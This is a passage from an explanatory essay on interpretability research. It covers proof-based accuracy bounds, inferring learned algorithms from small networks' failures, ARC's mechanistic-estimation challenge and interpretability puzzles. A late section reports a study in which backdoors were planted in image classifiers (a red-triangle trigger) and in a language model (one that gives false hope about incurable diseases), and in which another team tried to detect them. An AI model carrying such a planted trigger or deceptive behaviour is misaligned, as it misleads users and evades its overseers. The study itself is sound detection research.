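Checking the simpler lists takes about four million times less computation than trying every list, but the upper limit it proves on the number of errors is nearly 60 times the actual number. The proof can still help to find those errors, because it identifies lists that the network certainly gets right, so all the errors must be among the remaining 4.7 percent. Random tests within that group would find errors about 21 times as often as random tests of all lists.

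The guaranteed accuracy is lower than the true accuracy because a proof must allow for the worst case in whatever it does not explain. The attention scores come from multiplying several weight matrices. In the product, the preference for larger numbers is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern, so a simple description fits very well. But each of the original matrices has small irregularities, and a proof that simplifies the matrices one at a time must allow for the errors combining in the most damaging way. The resulting error limit is so far above the real error that the guarantee is worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such irregularities do not build up in a real network.

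The size of the gap is also evidence of how good the explanation is. Proofs that treat the attention scores as a single pattern tended to give higher guarantees for networks in which that pattern was more dominant. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats such proofs as a way to judge an explanation, because a good explanation should give a high guarantee with little computation. If a proof that certifies individual lists gave a guarantee equal to the true accuracy, it would certify every list the network gets right, and the remaining lists would be all of the network's failures.

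For larger networks, Gross and colleagues suggest estimating how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst. The resulting figure could be much closer to the true accuracy, but it would no longer be a guarantee.

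## Can failures alone show which algorithm was learned?

Trying to infer a network's learned algorithm from its wrong answers requires only running it on chosen inputs, not access to its weights. But many algorithms can produce the same wrong answer, so how much a failure reveals depends on which ones it rules out.

### One string that separates two rules

The two small letter-repeating transformers that have trouble with immediate repeats also work differently, even though their losses on random test strings are similar (1.24 and 1.40). Their author concluded from the weights that the modified one-layer network mainly copies the letter six places before the one it has to predict. The two-layer network seemed to suppress the most recent letters and copy from the first block, though the author was less confident about this.

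Every training string repeats one six-letter block four times, so both rules always give the right letter after the first block, and none of the roughly 309 million possible blocks distinguishes them. The network was therefore tested on strings that start with two different blocks, such as XYZRSTABCDEF. For the next letter, one rule predicts A, the letter six places back, and the other predicts X, the first letter of the first block. The task defines no right answer for such a string, so neither prediction is a mistake.

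The author measured each network's loss on both continuations, averaged over many strings of this form:

| Last 12 letters | One layer, modified | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| XYZRSTXYZRST | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| ABCDEFABCDEF | 0.73 | 6.42 |

Guessing uniformly among 26 letters would give a loss of 3.26. The two-layer network's loss of 6.42 means it typically gave each letter of ABCDEFABCDEF a probability below 0.2 percent, as we would expect if it copies from the first block.

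The result for the one-layer network is less clear. As predicted, it assigns a higher probability to ABCDEFABCDEF, but the difference is small. A network that strictly copied from six places back would get the first six letters of XYZRSTXYZRST wrong. The total loss on that continuation is about 12, so even if those six letters caused all of it, their loss would average about 2 per letter, which is better than guessing. The network must therefore use some other information. For example, it may find an earlier occurrence of the current letter and copy the letter that followed it. The test therefore separates the two networks, but it also counts against the simplest version of the author's rule.

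One string can provide more evidence about which rule a network learned than thousands of others. The strength of the evidence from an answer is the ratio of the probabilities that two rules give it. If both rules give the observed letter a probability of 0.95, the ratio is 1, and even a thousand such letters favour neither rule. If one rule gives the letter a probability of 0.95 and the other gives it 0.05, a single letter favours the first rule by 19 to 1.

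But someone has to think of the rules before looking for a string on which they disagree. In this case, the rules came from the weights.

### Different ways of being wrong

An ordinary accuracy score records only whether an answer is right. Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, recorded how each answer was wrong. They trained small transformers to copy a string of *a*'s and *b*'s, to flip it by exchanging the two letters, or to reverse it. For each wrong answer, they checked whether it was too short or too long, and whether it matched the right answer as far as the two overlapped. If the right answer is *abbab*, for example, these three outputs are all wrong, but in different ways:

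| Output | Length | Overlapping part |
|---|---|---|
| *abb* | Too short | Correct |
| *abbabbb* | Too long | Correct |
| *abaab* | Correct | Wrong |

In the main experiments, the training strings had 31 to 40 letters. All the networks failed almost as soon as strings got longer than that, and error rates quickly approached 100 percent. The networks that copied or flipped usually stopped too early, but the letters they produced were mostly right. The reversing networks were wrong from the start, which may make them look worse than they are. A reversed string begins with the last letter of the input, so a network that reversed only the first 40 letters of a 45-letter string would also seem wrong from the start.

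Networks trained only to copy or only to flip made few or no errors on strings shorter than those in training. Networks trained on all three tasks got nearly all the shorter strings wrong when copying or flipping, but only because they failed to stop. Their answers began with the correct string and then continued with extra letters, often by repeating the last one.

In another version of the tasks, the network had to pad its answer to 70 symbols with a *c* followed by *d*'s. A training string of 31 to 40 letters needs 30 to 39 symbols of padding, but a string of 10 letters needs 60, so the network can't match both the familiar amount of padding and the familiar total length. As training continued, the copying and flipping networks increasingly produced a familiar amount of padding and ended their answers too soon.

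Zavoral and colleagues infer that the networks learn both the operation and structural habits, such as typical lengths, and that the habits often determine the output when the two conflict. The padding errors are good evidence of the habits, because the amount of padding has nothing to do with copying letters. The correct answers on shorter strings are good evidence that some networks learned the operation in a fairly general form, because those networks had to stop at lengths that never occurred in training.

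The partly correct answers on longer strings are weaker evidence, because they include few, if any, positions beyond the fortieth. A network that can copy a letter at any position but stops too early would produce them, and so would a network that has learned to copy only at the first 40 positions. Zavoral and colleagues suggest blocking the symbols that end the answer, which would force the network to continue. Correct letters from position 41 onwards would be evidence that it can copy at any position, and random letters would be evidence that it learned to copy only at the first 40.

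### Wrong orders with the right parity

The most informative errors preserve part of the right answer. An example comes from state tracking, which means following something that changes step by step. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) models state tracking as a finite set of updates, with a rule for combining any two into one. In the parity task, for instance, the updates are "flip" and "leave unchanged".

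Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to follow three or five objects through 100 rearrangements and give the order of the objects after each one. The obvious method applies the rearrangements one at a time, but the researchers found no evidence that any network did this. The networks used one of two other methods:

- The associative method combines neighbouring rearrangements into one, then combines the results in the same way. Each round doubles the number of steps covered, so seven rounds are enough for 128 steps.
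- The parity-associative method also works out early on whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. It then uses repeated combination to find the rest of the answer.

Any rearrangement is a series of swaps. For example, two swaps can turn ABC into BAC and then BCA. Starting from ABC, an even number of swaps can only produce ABC, BCA or CAB, so knowing the parity (whether the number of swaps is even or odd) reduces the six possible orders of three objects to three.

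The two methods lead to different errors on long sequences. The researchers measured how often each network gave the exact order and how often its answer at least had the right parity, then found the length at which each accuracy fell below 98 percent. In the associative networks, both fell at the same length. In the parity-associative networks, accuracy on the exact order fell at a shorter length, so over a range of lengths many wrong answers still had the right parity.

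A few wrong answers could therefore be enough to tell the methods apart. With three objects, two of the five wrong orders have the right parity. If a network's errors fell randomly among the five, the chance that ten errors would all have the right parity would be about 1 in 10,000.

The researchers confirmed the difference inside the networks. In the parity-associative networks, a simple classifier could determine the parity from early-layer activations. When they replaced part of these activations with activations from a related sequence, the network gave answers with the wrong parity. Some early attention heads also attended mainly to the rearrangements that change the parity. With three objects, the clearest such head in a parity-associative network did this at 90 percent of the lengths tested, but no head in an associative network did so at more than about 3 percent.

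The errors matched these internal signs so well that Li, Guo and Andreas used errors alone to classify the networks in later experiments. In one experiment, they first trained networks to predict only the parity. Pretrained Pythia networks, which otherwise tended to learn the associative method, then consistently showed the parity-associative pattern of errors.

This is the best case for inferring an algorithm from failures, but the inference still has limits. The researchers say that the signs they looked for are necessary but not sufficient, and that the real mechanisms are probably more complex than either description. Errors with the right parity suggest that the network computes parity separately, but they don't show how it finds the rest of the answer, which the networks represented differently from one training run to the next. A diagnosis also holds only for the network tested, because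 changing only the order of the training data sometimes produced the other method.

### A rule that appears only on new inputs

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues used new strings such as `)(` to distinguish bracket classifiers that count from those that check nesting. A counting network should accept all these strings, while a nesting network should reject them all.

However, one group of networks rejected about 55 percent of the new strings, and their answers were nearly identical. They accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it if it began with a closing one. The percentage alone is also consistent with guessing or with a mixture of the two rules. The researchers had not designed their test to detect this third rule, and they found it only by comparing the networks' individual answers.

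These networks can't have been using the same rule on ordinary strings, because it would wrongly accept half of the unbalanced ones and the networks were more than 99 percent accurate. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from an early stage of training, and that the finished network suppresses it on familiar inputs but not on new ones. The rule appeared only in one-layer networks trained without weight decay. Some one-layer networks that ended up counting had passed through a similar stage. An out-of-distribution failure may therefore reveal a procedure that has almost no influence on the network's answers to ordinary inputs.

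An experiment that made every attention head attend equally to all earlier positions supports this caution. Accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.5 percent on average, but the networks' answers to the new strings often changed considerably. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24).

The same experiment showed that some of the heads that predict the nesting rule work against it. But the researchers flattened all the heads at once, so other heads may have caused some of the change.

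### Many arrangements behind the same answers

Networks that give the same answers can work differently inside. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), Wen, Li and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on strings with two types of bracket. At each step, a network has to predict which brackets can come next, and this depends on the type of the last unclosed bracket. A programmer would keep the open brackets in a stack and look at the top one. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that seem to do this by attending to the last unclosed bracket.

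A network's right answers reveal very little about its attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained networks from 40 random starts and compared their attention on the same string, using a measure that is 0 for identical patterns. The average difference was 2.20 for one design and 2.27 for another, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. All the networks were at least 97 percent accurate, but most did not attend mainly to the last unclosed bracket. They also prove that a network can solve the task perfectly while attending equally to every earlier position.

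Perfect answers at every length do reveal something more abstract, however. Wen and colleagues consider networks whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. They prove that, under mild conditions, such a network can be perfect at all lengths only if each matching pair of brackets cancels out in the second layer. The argument runs as follows:

1. Inserting a matching pair such as `()` into a string doesn't change which bracket is the last unclosed one.
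2. Suppose each inserted pair leaves a small trace in the output of the second attention layer.
3. After enough insertions, the traces outweigh everything else in that output.
4. Two strings with different unclosed brackets then look almost the same to the rest of the network, so it can't predict correctly for both.

The theorem suggests looking for failures in long strings with many completed pairs. The researchers trained networks of this kind on strings of fewer than 28 brackets and tested them on strings of 400 to 500. Networks in which pairs cancelled less well were generally less accurate on the long strings. When the researchers penalized networks for changing their predictions after nested pairs were inserted, the pairs cancelled better and accuracy on long strings rose.

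A failure on long strings can therefore show that this balance is imperfect, much as errors on near ties revealed a slight imbalance in ARC's ten-weight network. But many patterns of attention can satisfy the balance condition, and we cannot tell from the failure which one the network approximates.

### Shared mistakes without a shared procedure

A description of a network can mislead even if it reproduces the network's mistakes as well as its right answers, as Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer transformers on nested strings with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. The networks predicted closing brackets perfectly on familiar arrangements and almost perfectly on new ones. On strings with deeper nesting, their accuracy fell to about 75 percent.

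The researchers then simplified the second layer's attention using a common method for understanding networks. An attention head compares vectors to decide where to attend, and the researchers kept only the main directions in which these vectors vary. With four of the 32 dimensions left, the simplified network gave the same answer as the original on nearly all strings with familiar arrangements. It often gave a different answer on new arrangements, where the original was almost always right.

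A version with eight dimensions also made some of the same mistakes as the original. When either network failed on shallower brackets, it tended to attend to a bracket exactly two levels too high or too low. The vectors clearly separate odd depths from even ones, so it makes sense that a network would confuse level 4 with level 6 more often than with level 5. But the original often succeeded on brackets at levels 11 and 12, where the simplified network did badly. The simplified network kept the distinction between odd and even depths but lost finer details that the original used on deeper strings.

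Simplification can also make a network look more accurate than it is. Friedman and colleagues replaced the second layer's attention with a version that attends only to the highest-scoring position. The simplified network closely matched the original on new arrangements but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting, so studying it alone would miss some of the original's failures.

A similar gap appeared in larger transformers trained on Java code. The simplified versions matched the originals less closely on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, especially when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75 percent in Java and to as little as 61 percent in the other languages. Java code with deeper nesting showed no noticeable gap. The researchers suggest that other clues in human-written code may help the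 network choose the right bracket.

### What failure on longer inputs suggests

Failures may be better evidence of the kind of procedure a network has learned than of the exact procedure. Researchers have suggested that transformers handle inputs longer than those in training when a short program in the language RASP can solve the task. RASP's operations, such as selecting positions and combining their contents, correspond to the parts of a transformer. If trained networks contain such programs, researchers should be able to extract them from networks that succeed on long inputs but not from those that fail.

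Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, tested this on small transformers. Their method first rewrites a network as an equivalent program. It then removes every part that has little effect on the answers and, where possible, replaces other parts with simple standard operations. This reduced a program for finding the most frequent letter in a string from 16,201,616 lines to three.

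The researchers trained the networks on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted an extraction as successful if the short program gave the same answers as the network on at least 90 percent of inputs.

| | Networks succeed on longer inputs | Short program found | Networks fail on longer inputs | Short program found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
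| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Failure on longer inputs was thus a reliable sign that the method would find no short program. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that such networks probably rely on more tangled mechanisms. That is plausible, but the method can also fail for technical reasons, so finding no program doesn't prove that none exists. It also found no program for five languages that networks handled well, and technical problems may explain some of those cases.

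The 90 percent criterion is also too loose for studying rare failures, because a program can meet it and still miss every one of them.

Good performance on long inputs doesn't identify a single program either. Huang and colleagues extracted two different programs from networks that had learned to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring letters occurs twice. One uses a separate step to process groups of three letters, and the other relies only on attention.

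An extracted program can, however, suggest inputs that would test it. The program for copying strings without repeated letters finds the earlier occurrence of the current letter and outputs the letter that followed it. As with AABBCC, it should have trouble with a string such as ABAC, because A is followed by B in one place and by C in another. A network that copied by position would not have this trouble, so testing the trained network on a few strings with repeated letters would distinguish the two methods.

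## Small test models that are less than perfect

Some researchers study test models that make mistakes because the mistakes can reveal when an explanation describes only the task's intended algorithm. Such an explanation predicts 100 percent accuracy, which is correct for a perfect network even if the network works differently. If a network is right 95.3 percent of the time, the prediction is off by 4.7 percentage points, and only an account of what the weights do can explain the real accuracy.

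### Choosing a network to study

A test model's task should have a right answer that a computer can find without the network. For example, a program can generate a million lists of numbers, sort them, and count how often a network fails to find the second-largest.

Casper's secret formula also gave a right answer for every pair, but Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argue in *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* that recovering the formula from his transformer would be intractable. One participant found that the transformer was 99.7 percent accurate on the training pairs and 97.5 percent accurate on the others, which fits their view that it memorised examples.

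ARC trained the networks in *AlgZoo* on four kinds of task. They include recurrent networks and transformers, and have between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC believes researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex networks, compared with partly understanding enormous ones. Large language models can easily do the tasks in *AlgZoo*, so ARC considers fully understanding the small networks practically a prerequisite for understanding language models as fully.

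That inference is open to doubt. A large network has more neurons than a simple task needs and may do the task in a simpler way than a tiny network, which may have to use each neuron for several purposes.

The architecture affects how much there is to explain. ARC's recurrent networks add no constants to their weighted sums, so doubling every number in a list doubles every logit and leaves the answer unchanged. Others use attention-only transformers, which have fewer kinds of steps to describe.

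The designer also decides when to stop training. If training stops early, the network may still use memorised answers alongside a general method, as the small networks for modular addition did. Its errors may then come from the memorised part.

Errors can be left over from training or planted by the designer, and they can also be the goal of training. In *Setting up for failure*, Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) trained recurrent networks to reproduce the characteristic errors that people and animals make in a cognitive task, in order to discover mechanisms that could produce those errors in a brain. Making the same errors as an animal is weak evidence that a network uses the same mechanism, but the networks' activity also matched qualitative features of recordings from macaques, which is better evidence.

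### Finding the second-largest of ten numbers

ARC has put substantial effort into understanding a recurrent network with 432 weights, but has not fully succeeded. The network reads ten numbers, one at a time, and outputs the position of the second-largest. It has 16 hidden neurons, with 16 weights for the incoming number, 256 between the neurons and 160 for the ten logits. Its accuracy is 95.3 percent, so it gets about one list in 21 wrong.

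ARC's researchers rescaled the neurons and found five whose most important weights are close to +1, −1 or 0. If x is the incoming number and n₂ is the previous value of neuron 2, and so on, these neurons approximately follow five rules:

- Neuron 2 becomes ReLU(n₂ + n₄).
- Neuron 4 becomes ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄).
- Neuron 7 becomes ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x).
- Neuron 6 becomes ReLU(n₂ − x).
- Neuron 1 becomes ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x).

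Neurons 2 and 4 together keep a running maximum, the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the latest number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it, or zero if it doesn't. A short invented list shows how the rules work:

| Number read | 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Neuron 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Running maximum (neuron 2 + neuron 4) | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
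| Neuron 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Neuron 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The other three neurons compare the latest number with a maximum. Neuron 7 uses the maximum of the whole list so far, neuron 6 leaves out the number just before the latest, and neuron 1 leaves out the number before that. ARC calls the last two "leave-one-out" maxima. At the end of the example, neuron 7 holds 1 because the maximum, 6, is 1 more than the latest number, 5. Neuron 6 also holds 1, because leaving out the 3 doesn't change the maximum. Neuron 1 leaves out the 6, so its maximum falls to 5 and it holds 0.

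Leaving out the largest number reduces the maximum to the second-largest, and leaving out any other number doesn't change it. A full set of leave-one-out maxima therefore shows where the largest number is and how big the second-largest is. ARC's researchers extended this idea to build a network by hand that computes all ten maxima with 22 hidden neurons and is right 99 percent of the time.

But these maxima alone do not solve the task. The lists 6, 5, 2, 3 and 6, 2, 5, 3 have the same leave-one-out maxima, but their second-largest numbers are in different positions. The hidden state must contain other information that distinguishes the two lists.

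The running maximum also starts at zero, so it ignores negative numbers. If a list has at most one positive number, its second-largest number is negative, and these features don't record it. When each number is equally likely to be positive or negative, this happens in 11 of every 1,024 lists of ten numbers, or 1.1 percent. The hand-built network's error rate is also about 1 percent, though the match may be a coincidence. In the trained network, such lists could account for at most a quarter of the errors.

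Eleven of the trained network's 16 neurons are therefore still unexplained, and most of them have dense connections that don't reduce to a few simple weights. ARC's researchers have not matched most of the trained network's neurons to those of the hand-built network, which has more neurons. They also haven't worked out how the small differences between the real and rounded weights add up, and these differences matter more for the more complex neurons. The hand-built network is right 99 percent of the time, which shows that the features are useful but doesn't explain why the trained network is right 95.3 percent of the time.

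### Deducing an accuracy from the weights

ARC treats an explanation as a way to produce a mechanistic estimate, which is an estimate of a network's accuracy deduced from its weights instead of measured on sample inputs. For the 432-weight network, even "10 percent, because there are ten possible answers" counts as a mechanistic estimate, though a very poor one.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic methods with a network that outputs 0 or 1. Suppose an analyst runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. If the analyst treats the inputs as a random sample, they would estimate that the average output is close to 1. An analyst using a mechanistic method can't assume that the untested inputs behave like the tested ones, and so has to find a reason in the network's structure before reaching the same conclusion. ARC has no formal definition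 of "mechanistic", but avoiding random samples is a rough guide.

The explanation does not have to make sense to a person. ARC expects explanations of large networks to be as long as the networks and perhaps just as hard to read, and hopes an algorithm will turn them into estimates. A good estimate would show that someone has captured the network's structure in a usable form, but people might still not know which algorithm the network learned.

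The first of ARC's two scores compares an estimate's squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. If a network's true accuracy is p, testing it on N random lists gives an average squared error of

p(1 − p)/N.

For the 432-weight network and 1,000 lists, this is about 0.000045, so the estimate is typically off by 0.7 percentage points. Running the network once takes about 2,900 multiplications, so running it on all 1,000 lists takes roughly 3 million. A mechanistic method has to come within about 0.7 points, on average, using the same number of multiplications.

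Running a thousand random tests takes so little compute that nobody needs a mechanistic estimate to learn this network's accuracy. ARC wants mechanistic estimates for events so rare that sampling would almost never find them. In one of its examples, a disaster happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of the disaster is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, but observing the disaster would take about 10¹⁸.

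ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, given a suitable explanation of the network. In a simple version of this claim, the "explanation" could just state the answer, so ARC requires the method to answer many randomly chosen questions about the same network using one explanation of limited length.

### Counting surprises

ARC's other score, surprise accounting, is stricter. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the method, which measures surprise in bits. A result with a probability of one half carries one bit of surprise, and one with a probability of 1 in 2,048 carries 11. The total is the surprise of everything that had to be checked for the explanation, plus any surprise about the accuracy that remains after the explanation.

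For the ten-weight network, the count is:

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the neurons | 0 |
| Check the signs of ten weights, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Deduce the regions in which the network follows a single linear rule | 0 |
| Check which of two coefficients is larger in four regions | 4 |
| Check that the coefficients match to 1 part in 2,048 in the other two regions | 22 |
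| Compare the resulting estimate with the measured accuracy | About 0 |
| Total | About 40 |

Rescaling and deduction add nothing to the total because they would work for any weights of the right kind. More than half of the total comes from the close match between coefficients.

ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the bits of "optimization" used to select it. This number reflects how narrowly training had to choose among possible weights. ARC thinks 40 bits is plausible for the ten-weight network, since training probably had to make the coefficients almost equal.

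The comparison is rough because ARC did not measure the optimization separately. The number of bits in the weights sets an upper limit on it, which is 320 if each weight takes 32 bits. An explanation with 400 bits of surprise would clearly fail, but the claim that 40 bits is low enough depends on ARC's judgement about training.

The surprise accounting score is similar to the minimum description length that Lan and colleagues used to train networks, but it is used to evaluate an explanation of an existing network, not to choose a network for a given set of data.

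Explaining a larger network region by region also fails under surprise accounting, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. The 432-weight network takes up 13,824 bits at 32 bits per weight. Checking each of its regions would probably add far more surprise than that, so the explanation would be longer than a plain list of the weights.

### An open challenge

In January 2026, ARC challenged other researchers to estimate the 432-weight network's accuracy mechanistically and match random sampling using the same amount of computation. A method might land near 95.3 percent by luck, or because its designer already knew the figure. To guard against this, ARC suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, then averaging the squared error over many noisy versions. Using networks trained from different random starts would be a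 better test but would take more resources. ARC says a solution for most of the larger networks in *AlgZoo* would be a major breakthrough.

Averaging also makes it harder for an explanation to score well because two mistakes cancel out. An explanation could attribute the errors to the wrong lists and still give 95.3 percent for one network, but it would be unlikely to match the accuracy as the weights changed. Predicting which lists fail would be a more direct test, but ARC's score does not require it.

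Two readers responded to the challenge with partial explanations. One studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and described the signals they receive from the hidden state as

a(δ) · M + b(δ) · max(S, 0).

Here M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest, and a and b are coefficients that depend on δ, the number of steps since the largest number appeared. The formula accounts for 99.2 percent of the variation in these signals, though only about 95 percent in some subsets of the data. It treats a negative S as zero, which is consistent with the running maximum ignoring negative numbers. The reader could only partly explain how the weights produce this pattern and didn't know how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

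Martin Keane found that the hidden state follows a spiral as the network reads more numbers. The output weights convert the state's place on the spiral into a position in the list. The network must give different answers depending on whether the largest or the second-largest number came first, and a smaller shift in the hidden state distinguishes the two cases. Keane also found that the set of active ReLU neurons is quite stable after a large number arrives. When this set is known, the remaining steps combine into a single linear operation.

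In one experiment, Keane set every number except the largest two to zero, and the network's accuracy rose to 100 percent. The other eight numbers must therefore contribute to the failures. Their traces in the hidden state might interfere with the reading of the two largest. But setting them to zero also removes near ties between the second- and third-largest numbers, where an imprecise comparison would fail. Restoring only the third-largest number, at different distances from the second, would help separate these causes.

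A reply to Keane asked whether he could use his account to estimate the network's accuracy. To do that, he would have to deduce the correlations from the weights, since he had found them by observing the network on examples. Nobody appears to have met ARC's challenge so far.

ARC has made more progress with untrained networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a way to estimate the average output of a ReLU network with random weights. The method starts with the input distribution and approximates how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matches the squared error of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It often takes longer, though, because ARC has not optimised the software.

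The method first approximates each layer's activations as normally distributed, then corrects for the simplest departures from normality. Training can make more complicated departures important, and the method would miss them. The 432-weight network is especially poorly suited to this method because it is trained, is only 16 neurons wide, and applies its weights ten times in a row.

ARC hopes to start by explaining the random network, then update the explanation with each step of training. The associated paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), conjectures that a mechanistic method can match any other estimation method, given a record of how training or selection produced the weights. If this is right, the final weights may not be the best place to start explaining the 432-weight network.

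ARC has since launched a contest to improve its methods for random networks, and acknowledges in the announcement that trained networks are difficult "even for tiny models". The contest's second phase uses networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons and closes on 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

### Puzzles and repairs

Callum McDougall began a series of monthly puzzles in 2023 to help people practise analysing networks. The network in the August puzzle has to output, at each position in a string, the earliest letter that has appeared exactly once so far. For *abacb*, the answers are *a*, *a*, *b*, *b* and *c*. The network is a transformer with two layers of three attention heads. McDougall trained it for 50 passes through the data and kept the most accurate version, which had an accuracy of about 99 percent. He deliberately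 left in weaknesses that adversarial examples might exploit. He suggested that finding such examples might help people understand the network, although it was not the aim of the puzzle.

His own summary of the solution, however, focuses on how the network gets letters right. Some combinations of heads suppress letters that have appeared more than once, and others favour letters near the start. The three heads in the second layer split the alphabet between them. One handles *a* and *c*, another *d*, *e*, *f* and *j*, and the third *b*, *g*, *h* and *i*. The Bau Lab network that counts different letters also divides its alphabet into groups.

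The summary doesn't report any adversarial tests, but the groups suggest one. If a head has to divide its attention among several repeated letters, the network should make more errors when the repeated letters all belong to one group than when they belong to different ones.

McDougall's series inspired Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, one of which uses transformers that find the largest number in a list. Participants in the April 2026 puzzle submitted a notebook explaining the algorithm, with charts as evidence, which Bau Lab asked them to make clear and easy to follow. A clear explanation is valuable, but it can omit a rare failure without anyone noticing. It is harder to get a good score from ARC while missing a rare failure, but ARC's scores are weaker evidence that a person has understood anything.

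Alejandro Acelas designed a puzzle in which people try to repair a network. He took McDougall's transformer for recognising palindromes, here strings of 20 symbols whose second half mirrors the first, and set all the weights of one of its four attention heads to zero. Participants must choose new weights for that head without looking at the original weights or using gradient descent, the usual training method. The original network misclassified certain strings, but an analysis indicates that changing this one head is enough for perfect accuracy.

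A successful repair would show that someone understands what the missing head must supply to the rest of the network. It would not explain the original errors, because the new weights might work differently from the old ones.

Acelas also designed two harder puzzles about behaviour that tests on ordinary inputs don't reveal. In one, a transformer adds short binary numbers but does a related task on longer inputs. Participants may run it only on sequences of up to nine tokens and must predict its answers on sequences of 24.

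The other transformer reads 12 numbers and normally copies every other one, but five hidden patterns make it copy different positions. For example, if every number were a multiple of 3, it might copy the first three and the last three. About 10,000 inputs fit each pattern, and fewer than one input in 100,000 fits any of them. A thousand random inputs would therefore have less than a 1 percent chance of including one that does, and the rules discourage larger batches. Acelas had made only preliminary attempts at these two puzzles and thought they might be impossible with existing tools.

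### Which twin has the planted fault?

In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can find a planted fault by comparing two similar networks. One team trained pairs of image classifiers on CIFAR-10. For one network in each pair, the team added a small red triangle to the top left corner of 20 percent of the training images and labelled those images "truck". The two networks' accuracy on ordinary test images differed by only 0.4 percent on average, but adding the triangle made the faulty network classify images as "truck" about 90 percent of the time.

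A second team had to identify the faulty network in each pair without knowing about the triangle. It received a series of hints, including the average colours of the training images and the fact that 28 percent of the faulty network's training labels were "truck", compared with 10 percent of the clean network's.

| Method | Hint | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Change the pixels to raise the loss | None | 82% |
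| Change the pixels to raise the loss | Average colours | 82% |
| Change the pixels to raise the loss | Too many trucks | 100% |
| Measure which pixels influence the answer | None | 11 of 15 |
| Add random noise to the images | None | 58% |
| Add random noise to the images | Too many trucks | 54% |

The most successful method was the attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used on handwritten digits. With the hint about trucks, the second team could limit its comparison to that class and chose correctly every time. Random noise was little better than guessing. The result for influential pixels is less certain than it looks, because guessing would get at least 11 of 15 right about 6 percent of the time. The team also compared the networks' internal features by their effect on the "truck" logit and chose correctly in 9 of 15 pairs, which is quite likely by chance.

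The attack let the second team identify the faulty network, but it never recovered the red triangle, so the team did not learn the rule behind the fault. This is probably because the attack makes a tiny change to every pixel, whereas the fault depends on a large change to a few pixels in one corner.

In another round, the same attack distinguished ordinary networks from adversarially trained ones every time. This test was easier because one network in each pair had been trained against attacks of this kind.

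The researchers also planted behaviours in language models, but few of the methods for image networks worked on them. In one round, a model gave false hope about incurable diseases. A hint to ask for stories about people with cancer led to the discovery that it tended to end them with miraculous recoveries. Its structure was already enough to identify it as the faulty model, because it contained extra modules that its counterpart lacked.

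Planted faults make scoring easy because the designers know what they added, but the triangle rule has nothing to do with how the network recognises a truck. The errors in ARC's 432-weight network are more useful for studying the ordinary algorithm because they seem to come from the same neurons that produce its right answers, but nobody can look up their cause. In practice, an investigator also rarely has an otherwise identical network without the fault for comparison.

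Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, a contest that runs until 25 October 2026, uses faults that nobody planted. Its organisers take language models from a mathematics competition and change the problems to check whether each model relies on a misleading pattern. Participants must then judge from a model's behaviour or internals whether it answers a given problem robustly. The organisers can score these judgements without knowing the full mechanism, but some of their labels may be wrong, since a model that passes every check may still depend on a pattern that nobody thought to change.

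## Failures in realistic systems, and what clean tasks leave out

The networks in *AlgZoo* are trained on tasks with known right answers, and the smallest networks are simple enough to analyse completely. But finding the second-largest number in a list doesn't require a neural network, and training on such a narrow task may produce mechanisms that ordinary networks lack. For the systems people use in practice, researchers often can't name an intended algorithm for choosing a good move or continuing a text, so they can't always tell whether a surprising answer is a mistake. These networks are also far too large to study weight by weight.

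Some realistic systems fall between the two because a small part of their task has an exact answer. Nobody knows the best move in most Go positions, but the rules define when a player captures a group of stones. Whether a street exists and what a sum equals also have exact answers, even if the network learned from millions of taxi rides or web pages.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

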